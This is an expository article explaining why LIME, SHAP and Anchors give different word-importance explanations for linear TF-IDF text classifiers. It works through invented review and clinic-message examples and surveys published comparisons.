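# When explanation methods disagree on simple text classifiers: faulty methods or no single correct explanation?

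## Word-based classifiers, local explanations and disagreement between them

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as positive and negative reviews or spam and legitimate email. People affected by its decisions may want to know which words produced them. LIME, SHAP and Anchors, three of the best-known methods for explaining individual predictions, each pick out words from the document, but they often pick out different words for the same prediction. This happens even when the classifier is a logistic regression, a model whose weights can be read directly and whose predictions can be calculated by hand. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) gives an example with only two non-zero weights, +5 for "good" and −1 for "love". LIME gave both words a score, while Anchors returned only "good".

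Researchers disagree about what such mismatches show, and their dispute depends on a few lines of arithmetic. Some conclude that a method is defective, some that the methods measure different things, and others doubt that a single correct list of words exists.

### From a document to a decision

Learning algorithms usually need a list of numbers of fixed length, but a text is a string of symbols of any length. *Feature extraction*, part of the manual for the widely used Python machine learning library scikit-learn, presents the bag of words as a solution. The user fixes a vocabulary, and each document becomes a list of counts, one for each word in it. These counts don't record word order, so in the four-sentence example that accompanies scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, "this is the first document" and "is this the first document" receive identical lists.

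Raw counts give a lot of weight to words like "the", which occur everywhere and reveal little. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) multiplies each count by a factor for rarity. Write m_j for the number of times word j occurs in the document, N for the number of documents in the corpus, and N_j for the number of those that contain word j. The rarity factor is

v_j = log((N + 1) / (N_j + 1)) + 1

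and the TF-IDF value of the word is m_j × v_j. In the scikit-learn example "the" occurs in all four sentences, so its factor is 1. "Document" occurs in three and has a factor of 1.22, and "second" occurs in one and has a factor of 1.92. The sentence "this document is the second document" therefore has a value of 2.45 for "document", which it contains twice, 1.92 for "second", and 1 for each of the other words.

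By default, scikit-learn then divides every value by the length of the vector, √(Σ m_k² v_k²), so that every document's vector has length 1. After this rescaling, each word's value also depends on the other words in the document. In the sentence above, the rescaled value of "document" is 0.69. Deleting "second" raises it to 0.82, although the count and rarity of "document" are unchanged. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, note that this makes LIME harder to analyse, because LIME works by deleting words. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, do their main analysis of Anchors without the rescaling and then show that the same results hold with it.

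A logistic regression learns a coefficient λ_j for each word in the vocabulary from labelled examples. Lecture slides from Stanford University illustrate this with weights of +10 for a review that contains "awesome", −10 for "abysmal" and −2 for "mediocre". To score a document, the model multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by its coefficient, adds up the products, and adds a constant λ_0, the intercept. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns this score into a probability. The model classifies the document as "positive" if the probability exceeds one half, which happens exactly when the score is above zero.

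This example uses an invented review, "Good food, good wine, good price, superb view, slow service", and an invented model with an intercept of −0.75 and no rescaling.

| Word | Count m_j | Rarity v_j | TF-IDF value | Coefficient λ_j | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +2.25 |
| superb | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | +0.7 | +2.10 |
| slow | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.8 | −2.00 |
| service | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

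The remaining words also have coefficients of zero. The score is 2.25 + 2.10 − 2.00 − 0.75 = 1.6, the probability is 0.83, and the model classifies the review as positive.

The last column gives each word's contribution, the amount it adds to the score. Contributions and coefficients can rank words differently. "Slow" has the largest coefficient of the three in absolute size but the smallest contribution, because "good" occurs three times and "superb" is rarer. Some works use contributions instead of coefficients alone. For example, *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by its coefficient and sorts the words into supporting and contradicting evidence by the sign of the product.

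### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

The table above needed no special technique. Models that can be explained this way are called white-box models, and small decision trees are another example. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable* describes logistic regression as a prototypical white-box model because its form yields useful explanations without further processing.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. Many such methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on a neural network with billions of parameters as readily as on a logistic regression. LIME deletes words at random and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in output. SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and a reference value among the words. Anchors searches for a small set of words that keeps the prediction the same with high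 probability.

LIME, SHAP and Anchors all produce local explanations, which concern one prediction, whereas a global explanation concerns the whole model. Explanations taken directly from a model, without a post-hoc method, can be either global or local. In a logistic regression, the coefficients are global because they apply to every document, while the words' contributions are local because they depend on the counts in one review. LIME and SHAP are also feature attribution methods, which give each word a numerical score. Anchors returns a set of words without scores.

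Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, add that the term "white-box" can mislead, because often only part of a supposedly transparent model can be inspected. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a component of neural language models that researchers first took for a built-in explanation and later came to doubt. The claim is much stronger for a logistic regression, because its whole calculation is visible. It is harder to say whether a visible calculation is already an explanation.

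### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two separate senses. It is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. In the invented review, most readers would accept an explanation that marks "slow service" as the complaint. But the model's coefficient for "service" is zero, so highlighting that word is unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because it encourages unwarranted trust. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) therefore treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an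 ethical issue.

User studies therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Scoring an explanation against words that annotators have marked has the same weakness, since a model may rely on words no annotator would choose.

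For complex models, researchers therefore have only indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and describes validating faithfulness as still an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and recommend asking how faithful it is, for which models and which inputs. Their advice also applies when methods disagree, because a method that is accurate for one review can be misleading for another.

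### Measuring disagreement

Here, two explanations disagree when two methods give different accounts of the same prediction by the same model. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from two things that can look like it. First, retraining can produce a different model with similar accuracy but different explanations. Second, a method that relies on random sampling can explain the same prediction differently each time it is run. In one of their examples, two runs of SHAP on a single refused loan shared none of their top three features. A fair comparison between methods has to allow for such noise, so Lopardo and Garreau ran LIME and Anchors 100 times for each of their worked examples.

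The usual measures compare the top words in each list, or the order of the words. Suppose explanation A ranks the words of the invented review as good, superb, slow, service, and explanation B ranks them superb, good, service, slow.

**Overlap of the top k words** is the number of words that both top-k lists contain, divided by k. With k = 3, A and B share "good" and "superb", so the overlap is 2/3.

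**Jaccard similarity** is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. The two top-three lists share two words and contain four distinct words, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

**Rank correlation** compares the order of all the words in a chosen set and ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Each of the four words moves by one place between A and B, so the Spearman correlation is 0.6.

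When there are no ties, the formula for the last figure is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Kendall's coefficient, a common alternative, is based on pairs of words. A and B put four of the six pairs in the same order and two in the opposite order, so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Some papers report distances instead of similarities, so higher numbers mean more disagreement. *MCIR* (2026), for instance, subtracts the Jaccard similarity from 1 and converts Kendall's coefficient τ into (1 − τ)/2.

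*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which named the phenomenon, also defines stricter versions of top-k overlap. Rank agreement counts a shared word only if it holds the same position in both lists. For A and B, rank agreement is zero, while top-k overlap is two thirds. Sign agreement counts a shared word only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both explanations, which matters for a word like "slow". None of these measures compares the raw scores. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 thought such a comparison meaningless, since LIME's scores are the coefficients of a fitted model and SHAP's are shares of a prediction.

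A report that two methods disagree means little unless it states how disagreement was measured. Rank correlation over a whole document gives weight to the order of words that hardly affect the classifier's score, which are most of the words in a long review. Anchors is harder to compare with other methods because it returns an unordered set of words whose size the user cannot fix in advance. Lopardo and Garreau therefore cut the other method's ranked list to the length of the anchor and compute the Jaccard similarity between the two sets.

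### Why simple models are the test case

Krishna and colleagues note that the ground truth, the answer that would settle which explanation is correct, is typically unavailable for the complex models that people use explanation methods on. If LIME and SHAP disagree about a neural network, either or both could be wrong, and the network is too complicated for anyone to tell by inspection.

If two methods name different words as the most important in a logistic regression on word counts, the cause cannot be a hidden part of the model, because anyone can work out what each change to the text would do. In the invented review, removing "superb" lowers the score from 1.6 to −0.5 and flips the decision. Removing every "good" lowers the score to −0.65 and also flips the decision, but removing only one leaves the score positive at 0.85. Removing "slow" raises it to 3.6.

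There is also a practical reason to study simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau call it a risky bet to use an explanation method on a very complex model when nobody has shown that it behaves sensibly on a simple one. Comparing explanations with a logistic regression is therefore a standard check, and Madsen and colleagues report that LIME's inventors used it to argue that their method was faithful.

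The check assumes that the simple model supplies a right answer, and opinions differ on whether it does. Lopardo and Garreau hold that contributions rank the words of a document unambiguously. Sarpong and Commey (2026), writing about attribution methods in general in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two explanations is correct, because each method makes its own assumptions about what importance is.

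There are therefore four possible diagnoses when methods disagree about a model this simple, and more than one may hold. A method may be faulty, with output that misstates what the model computes or changes with some arbitrary setting. The methods may compute different things, such as how much a word adds to the score and which words suffice to keep the decision. The coefficients may leave out information about the data that is needed to interpret a large coefficient, such as which words tend to occur together. Or "importance" may not be defined precisely enough for any one ranking of the words to be the correct one.

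## What LIME, SHAP and Anchors compute on the same linear text classifier

The methods disagree even on a constructed example with three words. Suppose a clinic uses a linear classifier to mark patients' messages as urgent if their score is above zero. The model uses TF-IDF values without rescaling, so each occurrence of a word adds a fixed amount, λ_j × v_j, to the score. The intercept is −1. A patient writes: "Chest pain since Monday. Pain when I breathe in, pain at night. Also need a refill."

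| Word | Count m_j | Weight per occurrence λ_j × v_j | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 3 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| chest | 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| refill | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The score is 2.4 + 2.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, so the model classifies the message as urgent. The model's vocabulary contains only these three words, so the calculations below leave out the rest of the message, which doesn't affect the score.

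With three words there are only eight ways to keep or delete whole words:

| Words left in the message | Score | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain, chest, refill | 2.9 | 0.95 | urgent |
| pain, chest | 3.4 | 0.97 | urgent |
| pain, refill | 0.9 | 0.71 | urgent |
| chest, refill | 0.5 | 0.62 | urgent |
| pain | 1.4 | 0.80 | urgent |
| chest | 1.0 | 0.73 | urgent |
| refill | −1.5 | 0.18 | not urgent |
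| none | −1.0 | 0.27 | not urgent |

Deleting any one word leaves the decision as it was. Deleting both "pain" and "chest" reverses it.

### LIME

LIME approximates a classifier near one document with a simpler, linear model and presents that model's coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. The simpler model's inputs record only whether each word is present, even if the classifier itself uses features that are much harder to read. In one demonstration, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class.

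Mardaoui and Garreau describe the default version for text, which works as follows:

1. LIME lists the d distinct words of the document and makes 5,000 copies of it.
2. For each copy, it draws a number s between 1 and d, with equal probability, and deletes s randomly chosen words. All occurrences of a chosen word disappear.
3. The classifier processes every copy. LIME stores the output next to a row of ones and zeros that records which words are still there.
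4. Each copy receives a weight, which is higher the fewer words it has lost.
5. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's outputs from the ones and zeros, and shows the user the largest coefficients.

The weight in step 4 is exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d) measures how far the copy is from the original. The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls as D grows. At the default ν = 0.25, the weight is 0.87 for a copy that has lost a quarter of its words, 0.50 for one that has lost half, and 0.02 for one that has lost nine tenths.

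Step 5 is a weighted regression. If y_i is the classifier's output for copy i, π_i is the weight of that copy, and z_ij is 1 when word j is present, LIME looks for the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_i π_i × (y_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij)²

plus a small penalty on large coefficients. With 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words, Mardaoui and Garreau consider the penalty negligible. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to a fixed number of words, which they select before the final fit. The mathematical analysis leaves out that selection.

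Since LIME deletes either all occurrences of a word or none, the score of any copy of the patient's message is

−1 + 2.4 z_pain + 2.0 z_chest − 0.5 z_refill.

The classifier's score is already a linear function of the ones and zeros, so one set of coefficients fits all the copies perfectly, and the weights in step 4 make no difference. LIME returns 2.4 for "pain", 2.0 for "chest" and −0.5 for "refill", so "pain" ranks first. For other models, the bandwidth can matter a great deal.

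The same reasoning applies to any linear score on TF-IDF values without rescaling. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that if a model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. They also prove that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of the individual models. When LIME deletes words, a linear score behaves like a sum of these one-word models, each multiplied by its word's contribution, so LIME returns those contributions.

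LIME usually explains the probability instead of the score. The sigmoid function flattens differences near 0 and 1, so the probability is not linear in the words and the regression can only approximate it. If all copies of the patient's message have equal weight, the coefficients become 0.44 for "pain", 0.36 for "chest" and −0.05 for "refill". The order is the same, but "refill" is half as large relative to "pain" as it was before. Ribeiro and colleagues also allow LIME to explain a yes-or-no output. "Pain" and "chest" would then tie, because the message stays urgent as long as either word is left.

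For rescaled TF-IDF values, which every deletion changes, Mardaoui and Garreau approximate LIME's behaviour for a very wide bandwidth, at which all copies count equally. If φ_j is the rescaled TF-IDF value of word j in the full document, LIME's coefficient for that word in a linear model is about

1.36 × λ_j × φ_j.

The constant comes from the rescaling. In copies where a given word survives, LIME has deleted about a third of the words on average. This multiplies the vector's length by about √(2/3), so rescaling raises the surviving word's value by a factor of about 1.22. Copies in which two given words survive have lost fewer words on average, so the factor is about 1.15. The regression combines these into 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

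The approximation requires that no single word dominates the document's vector. LIME still ranks words by their contributions because the constant is the same for every word. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a document with 29 distinct words and found a close match with the formula, even though they used the default bandwidth rather than a wide one. Their general guarantee that repeated runs will agree is much weaker, since the number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words.

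### SHAP

SHAP compares the message with an average message, whereas LIME compares it with copies that have some words removed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for this message and the average prediction.

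Let F(S) be the score one would expect for a message after learning only the counts of the words in a set S. With M words in the vocabulary, the SHAP value of word j is

Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ F(S with j added) − F(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The second bracket is the change in the expected score on learning the count of word j. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before j. For a vocabulary of three words, this share is 1/3 if S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one word, and 1/3 for the set of two. A SHAP value is therefore the average effect of learning a word's count, over every order in which one could learn the counts.

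Suppose the clinic's messages contain "pain" 2 times on average, "chest" 0.1 times and "refill" 0.4 times. The average score is then −1 + 1.6 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. We then reveal the patient's message one word at a time. Learning that "pain" occurs three times instead of the expected two raises the expected score by 0.8, to 1.4. Learning that "chest" occurs once raises it by 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8, to 3.2. Learning that "refill" occurs once lowers it by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, to the actual score of 2.9.

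If the words occur independently of one another, the order of these steps is irrelevant, because the count of one word reveals nothing about the others. "Chest" adds 1.8 whether it comes first or last. The long sum then shrinks to a formula that Lundberg and Lee give for linear models:

SHAP value of word j = λ_j × (φ_j − E[φ_j]),

where φ_j is the word's TF-IDF value in this document and E[φ_j] is its average over the reference documents. SHAP returns 0.8 for "pain", 1.8 for "chest" and −0.3 for "refill", so "chest" leads. Three mentions of "pain" are only one more than usual at this clinic, while "chest" is a rare word.

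Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties together. The numbers and a starting figure must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), features missing from the input must receive zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before. In the example, 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.8 − 0.3 = 2.9, which matches the prediction only if the starting figure is the average score, 0.6. The paper's formula for linear models uses the intercept instead, which would give 1.3.

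SHAP and LIME are closely related. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values without the penalty and with different weights for the copies. Their version, Kernel SHAP, gives infinite weight to the complete input and to the input with every feature removed, which forces the fitted model to match the classifier at both points. They criticise LIME's own weights as a heuristic choice that can break local accuracy. For example, when LIME explains the probability for the patient's message using equally weighted copies, the fitted model gives the full message a probability of 1.03, while the classifier gives it 0.95.

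For the score, however, LIME's numbers add up exactly, since −1 + 2.4 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.9. The baseline, rather than the choice of weights, therefore explains why LIME puts "pain" first and SHAP puts "chest" first. If the baseline were an empty message instead of an average one, every E[φ_j] would be zero and SHAP would return 2.4, 2.0 and −0.5, the same as LIME. SHAP would also put "pain" first, for the same message and model, at a clinic whose messages contained "pain" fewer than 0.75 times on average.

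LIME's version for tables of numbers gives further evidence that the baseline is responsible. It divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, and draws new values from them instead of deleting features. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove that for a linear model this gives the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the average value in the example's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. If the four bins had averages of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the example fell in the last one, LIME would multiply the coefficient by 7 − 3 = 4. This is much closer to SHAP's comparison with an average than to the deletions of the text version. A feature whose value lies in a middle bin can therefore receive a score of zero, however large its coefficient.

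A word that is missing from the document still has a SHAP value, because its count of zero differs from the average count that SHAP uses as its baseline. *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a SHAP tutorial on film reviews, notes that absent words are often as important as those present, and gives the absence of "bad" as an example. If the clinic's vocabulary also contained "dizzy", with a weight of 1.0 per occurrence and an average count of 0.2, its SHAP value for the patient's message would be −0.2. LIME and Anchors can never return "dizzy" for this message, because they only remove words that are there.

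The tutorial applies the formula to the score, or log-odds, of a logistic regression. LIME usually explains the probability, so with common settings the two methods may be explaining different outputs. LIME also edits the text and then recalculates the TF-IDF values, which produces the factor of 1.36. Linear SHAP works on the finished TF-IDF values, so rescaling adds no such factor.

All of this assumes that words occur independently, or that the user chooses to ignore their correlations. If "chest" and "pain" tend to appear together, learning that a message contains "chest" also raises the expected count of "pain". The interventional version of SHAP changes one word's count and leaves the others alone, which gives the formula above. The observational version also updates the other words' expected counts. The SHAP software library offers both for linear models, and the observational option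 shares credit among correlated features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application.

### Anchors

LIME's inventors proposed Anchors two years after LIME. Anchors considers sets of words from the document, each called an anchor. An anchor's precision is the probability that the classifier makes the same decision when the anchor's words are kept and the other words may be removed. By default, Anchors requires a precision of at least 0.95.

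Many anchors may reach this level, and the complete document always does. The original idea was to choose the anchor with the widest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the most documents. But calculating coverage can require a lot of computation, and short anchors tend to apply to more documents, so the standard software looks for the shortest anchor that is precise enough.

Lopardo and colleagues show that the Anchors software in effect flips a fair coin for each occurrence of a word outside the anchor, either keeping the occurrence or replacing it with a placeholder. The placeholder isn't in a TF-IDF vocabulary, so replacing a word has the same effect as deleting it. Unlike LIME, Anchors treats the three occurrences of "pain" in the patient's message separately, so a copy may contain any number of them from zero to three.

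The example is small enough to calculate the precision of each one-word anchor exactly:

- Keep "chest". The score can't fall below −1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, even if every "pain" disappears and "refill" stays. The message is always urgent, so the precision is 1.
- Keep one "pain". The decision changes only if "chest" disappears, with probability 1/2, and both other occurrences of "pain" disappear, with probability 1/4. The precision is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.
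- Keep "refill". The decision changes if "chest" disappears and at most one "pain" survives. Each of these has a probability of 1/2, so the precision is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

"Chest" is the only one-word anchor whose precision reaches 0.95, so Anchors returns it as the explanation. Keeping two occurrences of "pain" would also guarantee an urgent decision, since −1 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, but that anchor is longer. Keeping "refill" gives a precision of 0.75, the same as keeping "Monday", a word the model ignores.

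This result depends on Anchors flipping a separate coin for each occurrence of a word. If it deleted all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does, keeping "pain" would mean keeping all three. The score would then never fall below 0.9, and "pain" would be as good a one-word anchor as "chest".

For longer documents Lopardo and colleagues replace this counting with an approximation. Write a_j for the number of occurrences of word j in the anchor. Every other occurrence survives with a probability of one half, so the score of a random copy has

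mean λ_0 + ½ Σ λ_j v_j (m_j + a_j) and variance ¼ Σ (λ_j v_j)² (m_j − a_j).

When a document has many distinct words, the score is roughly normally distributed, and the precision is roughly the probability that a normal variable with this mean and variance is above zero. The proof requires non-zero coefficients and anchors no longer than half the document, and its error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of distinct words. The patient's message has only three words in the vocabulary, but the approximation is already close:

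| Anchor | Mean score | Standard deviation | Approximate precision | Exact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest | 1.95 | 0.74 | 0.996 | 1 |
| pain (one occurrence) | 1.35 | 1.18 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| refill | 0.70 | 1.22 | 0.717 | 0.75 |

These formulas also show which words Anchors selects first. Adding one occurrence of word j to the anchor raises the mean by λ_j v_j / 2 and lowers the variance by (λ_j v_j)² / 4. Neither change depends on the word's total count, m_j, so mentioning "pain" three times does not help it enter the anchor ahead of "chest".

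Lopardo and colleagues prove this for a version of Anchors that checks every possible anchor, uses the approximate precision, and chooses the most precise of the shortest candidates. On a linear classifier, that version adds words in order of λ_j × v_j, including every occurrence of the first word before adding the second, and stops once the anchor is precise enough. It never includes a word with a negative coefficient, which is why Anchors returned only "good" in the earlier example with weights of +5 for "good" and −1 for "love". The proof requires the intercept to be greater than minus half the document's score. The patient's message meets this condition because its intercept, −1, is greater than −1.45.

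In a linear model, word counts do not affect the ranking. They still limit how many occurrences of a word are available, and when rules check only for a word's presence, a high count can even remove the word from the anchor.

Unlike the version of Anchors in the proof, the real software does not always choose the most precise of the shortest anchors. A document with b words has 2^b − 1 possible anchors, or 2,047 for an 11-word review, so the software uses a faster search that estimates precision from samples and examines only promising candidates. Lopardo and colleagues compared its anchors with the ranking by λ_j × v_j for logistic regressions trained on reviews. On restaurant reviews, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.69, and it rose to 0.82 for reviews that the model classified as positive with a probability below 0.75. On the longer IMDB film reviews, the corresponding figures were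 0.32 and 0.59.

Their explanation is that when the model is confident, many short anchors are precise enough, and the software picks one of them more or less at random. The formula is therefore more reliable for difficult decisions than for easy ones. Classifying the patient's message is an easy decision, with a probability of 0.95, but only one single-word anchor is precise enough, so the software doesn't have to choose at random.

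### The three results side by side

| Word | LIME, on the score | SHAP, average message as baseline | Precision as a one-word anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain | **2.4** | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| chest | 2.0 | **1.8** | **1** |
| refill | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.75 |

Every number in this table is correct. Deleting all three occurrences of "pain" lowers the score from 2.9 to 0.5, a drop of 2.4, and deleting "chest" lowers it by 2.0. The SHAP values add up to 2.3, the difference in score between this message and the average one. No combination of deletions makes the message non-urgent as long as "chest" remains. None of the three calculations has sampling error, because the example is small enough to work out in full, and none depends on anything hidden in the model.

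SHAP and Anchors both put "chest" first, but for unrelated reasons. SHAP ranks it first because "chest" is rare in the clinic's messages. Anchors returns it because a single "chest" outweighs everything that counts against urgency, while a single "pain" does not. The anchor doesn't depend on average word counts, so if "pain" became rarer at the clinic and moved to first place in SHAP, Anchors would still return "chest".

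The disagreement also depends on how often the patient repeats a word. If the message contained "pain" only twice, the word's contribution would be 1.6 and LIME would rank "chest" first. SHAP would give "pain" a value of 0, because two mentions are the clinic's average, and "chest" would still be the only one-word anchor. All three methods would then agree on "chest", even though the model had not changed.

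Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that results like these let researchers compare explanation methods mathematically as well as by experiment. An experiment alone can be hard to interpret. For example, Lopardo and Garreau score each method by how much its words overlap with the words that contribute most to the classifier's score, taking as many words as the anchor contains. In the patient's message, "pain" contributes most, so LIME would score 1 and Anchors, which returns "chest", would score 0. Anchors would also score 0 if it returned "Monday", a word with no effect on the model.

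## The view that the model's own weights are the correct explanation

LIME, SHAP and Anchors produced different explanations of the patient's message, but the classifier calculated its score in only one way. On one view, that calculation is the correct explanation and any departure from it is an error. Lundberg and Lee's paper on SHAP starts from a similar idea: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". They reason that a simple model represents itself perfectly and people can understand it, so only a complex model needs a separate, simpler explanation.

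Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* that a logistic regression's feature contributions are the true importance scores, because the model adds them up to get its score. One could object that infinitely many sets of numbers add up to the same score, but they answer that the model uses only this one. By this standard, "pain" is the most important word in the patient's message, LIME is right, and SHAP and Anchors are wrong.

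White-box models also remove an ambiguity from testing. When an explanation of a complex model highlights an irrelevant word, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may rely on that word. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues that all kinds of tests have this problem except comparison with an interpretable model, which has other limits. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) make the same argument against judging explanations by annotators' choices or the known rule behind artificial data, since a trained model may follow neither.

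### Two tests on text

In 2022, Lopardo and Garreau began with classifiers simpler than logistic regression. One predicts "positive" whenever a review contains a given word. LIME gave that word a high weight and Anchors returned it, so both methods explained the classifier correctly.

LIME and Anchors disagree on a small decision tree that predicts "positive" if a review contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives "good" the highest weight and gives "not" and "bad" equal, smaller weights. If the review is long and LIME counts all its perturbed copies equally, the weights are about 0.7 for "good" and 0.2 for each of the other two. Anchors returns only "good", because that word by itself guarantees a positive prediction.

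Another tree requires both "very" and "good". When a review contained "very" four times, Anchors returned both words. With a fifth "very", it returned only "good", although the tree's rule was the same. This happens because Anchors uses a precision threshold of 0.95. If it keeps only "good" fixed, each "very" remains half the time, so the probability that at least one remains is 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 0.94 in the first review, just below the threshold, and 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 0.97 in the second, just above it. LIME gives the two words equal weight however often they occur. Lopardo and Garreau call the behaviour of Anchors surprising and undesirable, especially as the user doesn't control the word counts at which it happens.

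For logistic regressions, they scored the comparison with the ℓ-index. This is the Jaccard similarity between a method's top words and the words with the largest contributions, λ_j × φ_j, averaged over all test reviews. For each review, both sets contain as many words as the review's anchor.

| Reviews | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| IMDB films | 0.94 | 0.22 |

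LIME was also much faster on long texts, at 0.7 seconds per film review against 34 for Anchors.

The scores for Anchors varied widely around their averages. On Yelp reviews the standard deviation was 0.43, close to the 0.45 it would be if every review scored either 0 or 1. Many anchors therefore probably consisted of a single word, which either was or wasn't the top contributor. Short anchors also made the test easier for LIME, which had to find only the largest contributor or the largest few.

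In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression to predict from admission notes whether a patient would die in hospital. For one note, they compared the model's own top words with those from SHAP and LIME. SHAP's list matched the model's almost exactly, but LIME's shared only two words with the model's, "intubated" and "unrespons" (a shortened form of "unresponsive").

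SHAP's list differed slightly from the model's. It had "coumadin", a blood thinner, where the model's list had "numbertoken", a placeholder for any number in the text. Admission notes are full of numbers, so the placeholder can contribute a lot to the score while occurring about as often as usual. SHAP counts only how far a word's contribution is from its average. If that explains the mismatch, omitting the placeholder is the correct result of SHAP's formula.

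### Why LIME passed one test and failed the other

Naylor and colleagues were not surprised that LIME did poorly, because earlier work had reported that its explanations were unstable. They conclude that LIME falls short when there are many features.

Lopardo and Garreau used LIME's text version, which deletes words from the review and fits one coefficient for each distinct word in it. On a linear model, the theory predicts that this version will rank words by their contributions, and it did. Naylor and colleagues ran LIME through interpret, a software library designed mainly for tables of numbers, and do not state which version they used. If they used the version for tables, LIME had to fit a coefficient for every word in the model's vocabulary, including the many not in the note. A few thousand random copies are too few to estimate that many coefficients accurately, especially for rare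 words, which would be absent from nearly all the copies. The version for tables also multiplies each coefficient by a difference between averages of bins, rather than by the word's TF-IDF value in the note, so its scores would differ from the contributions even without sampling error.

The text version could also perform poorly on a long note. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee that repeated runs will agree requires far more copies as the number of distinct words grows. Longer lists are also harder to match than lists of one or two words, because many words in a clinical note may contribute similar amounts and small errors can reorder them.

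Lopardo and Garreau's evidence is stronger because their figures are averages over three sets of reviews, while the detailed clinical comparison covers a single note. Together, the results support using LIME's text version to find the top few contributors in a review, but they don't show how accurate it is for lower-ranked ones.

### Tests on tables and artificial models

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, applied the same standard to 40 tabular datasets. They multiplied each feature's coefficient by its value, then measured the Spearman correlation between these products and the scores from LIME and SHAP, ignoring signs. For logistic regressions, both methods explained the log-odds, the model's score before the sigmoid. The researchers expected an accurate method's correlation to average about 0.7 or more, and no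 less than 0.5.

Both methods passed on 20 linear regressions, where LIME averaged 0.89 and SHAP 0.92. On 20 logistic regressions, LIME averaged only 0.26 and SHAP 0.21. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that neither method can yet be trusted for high-stakes classification.

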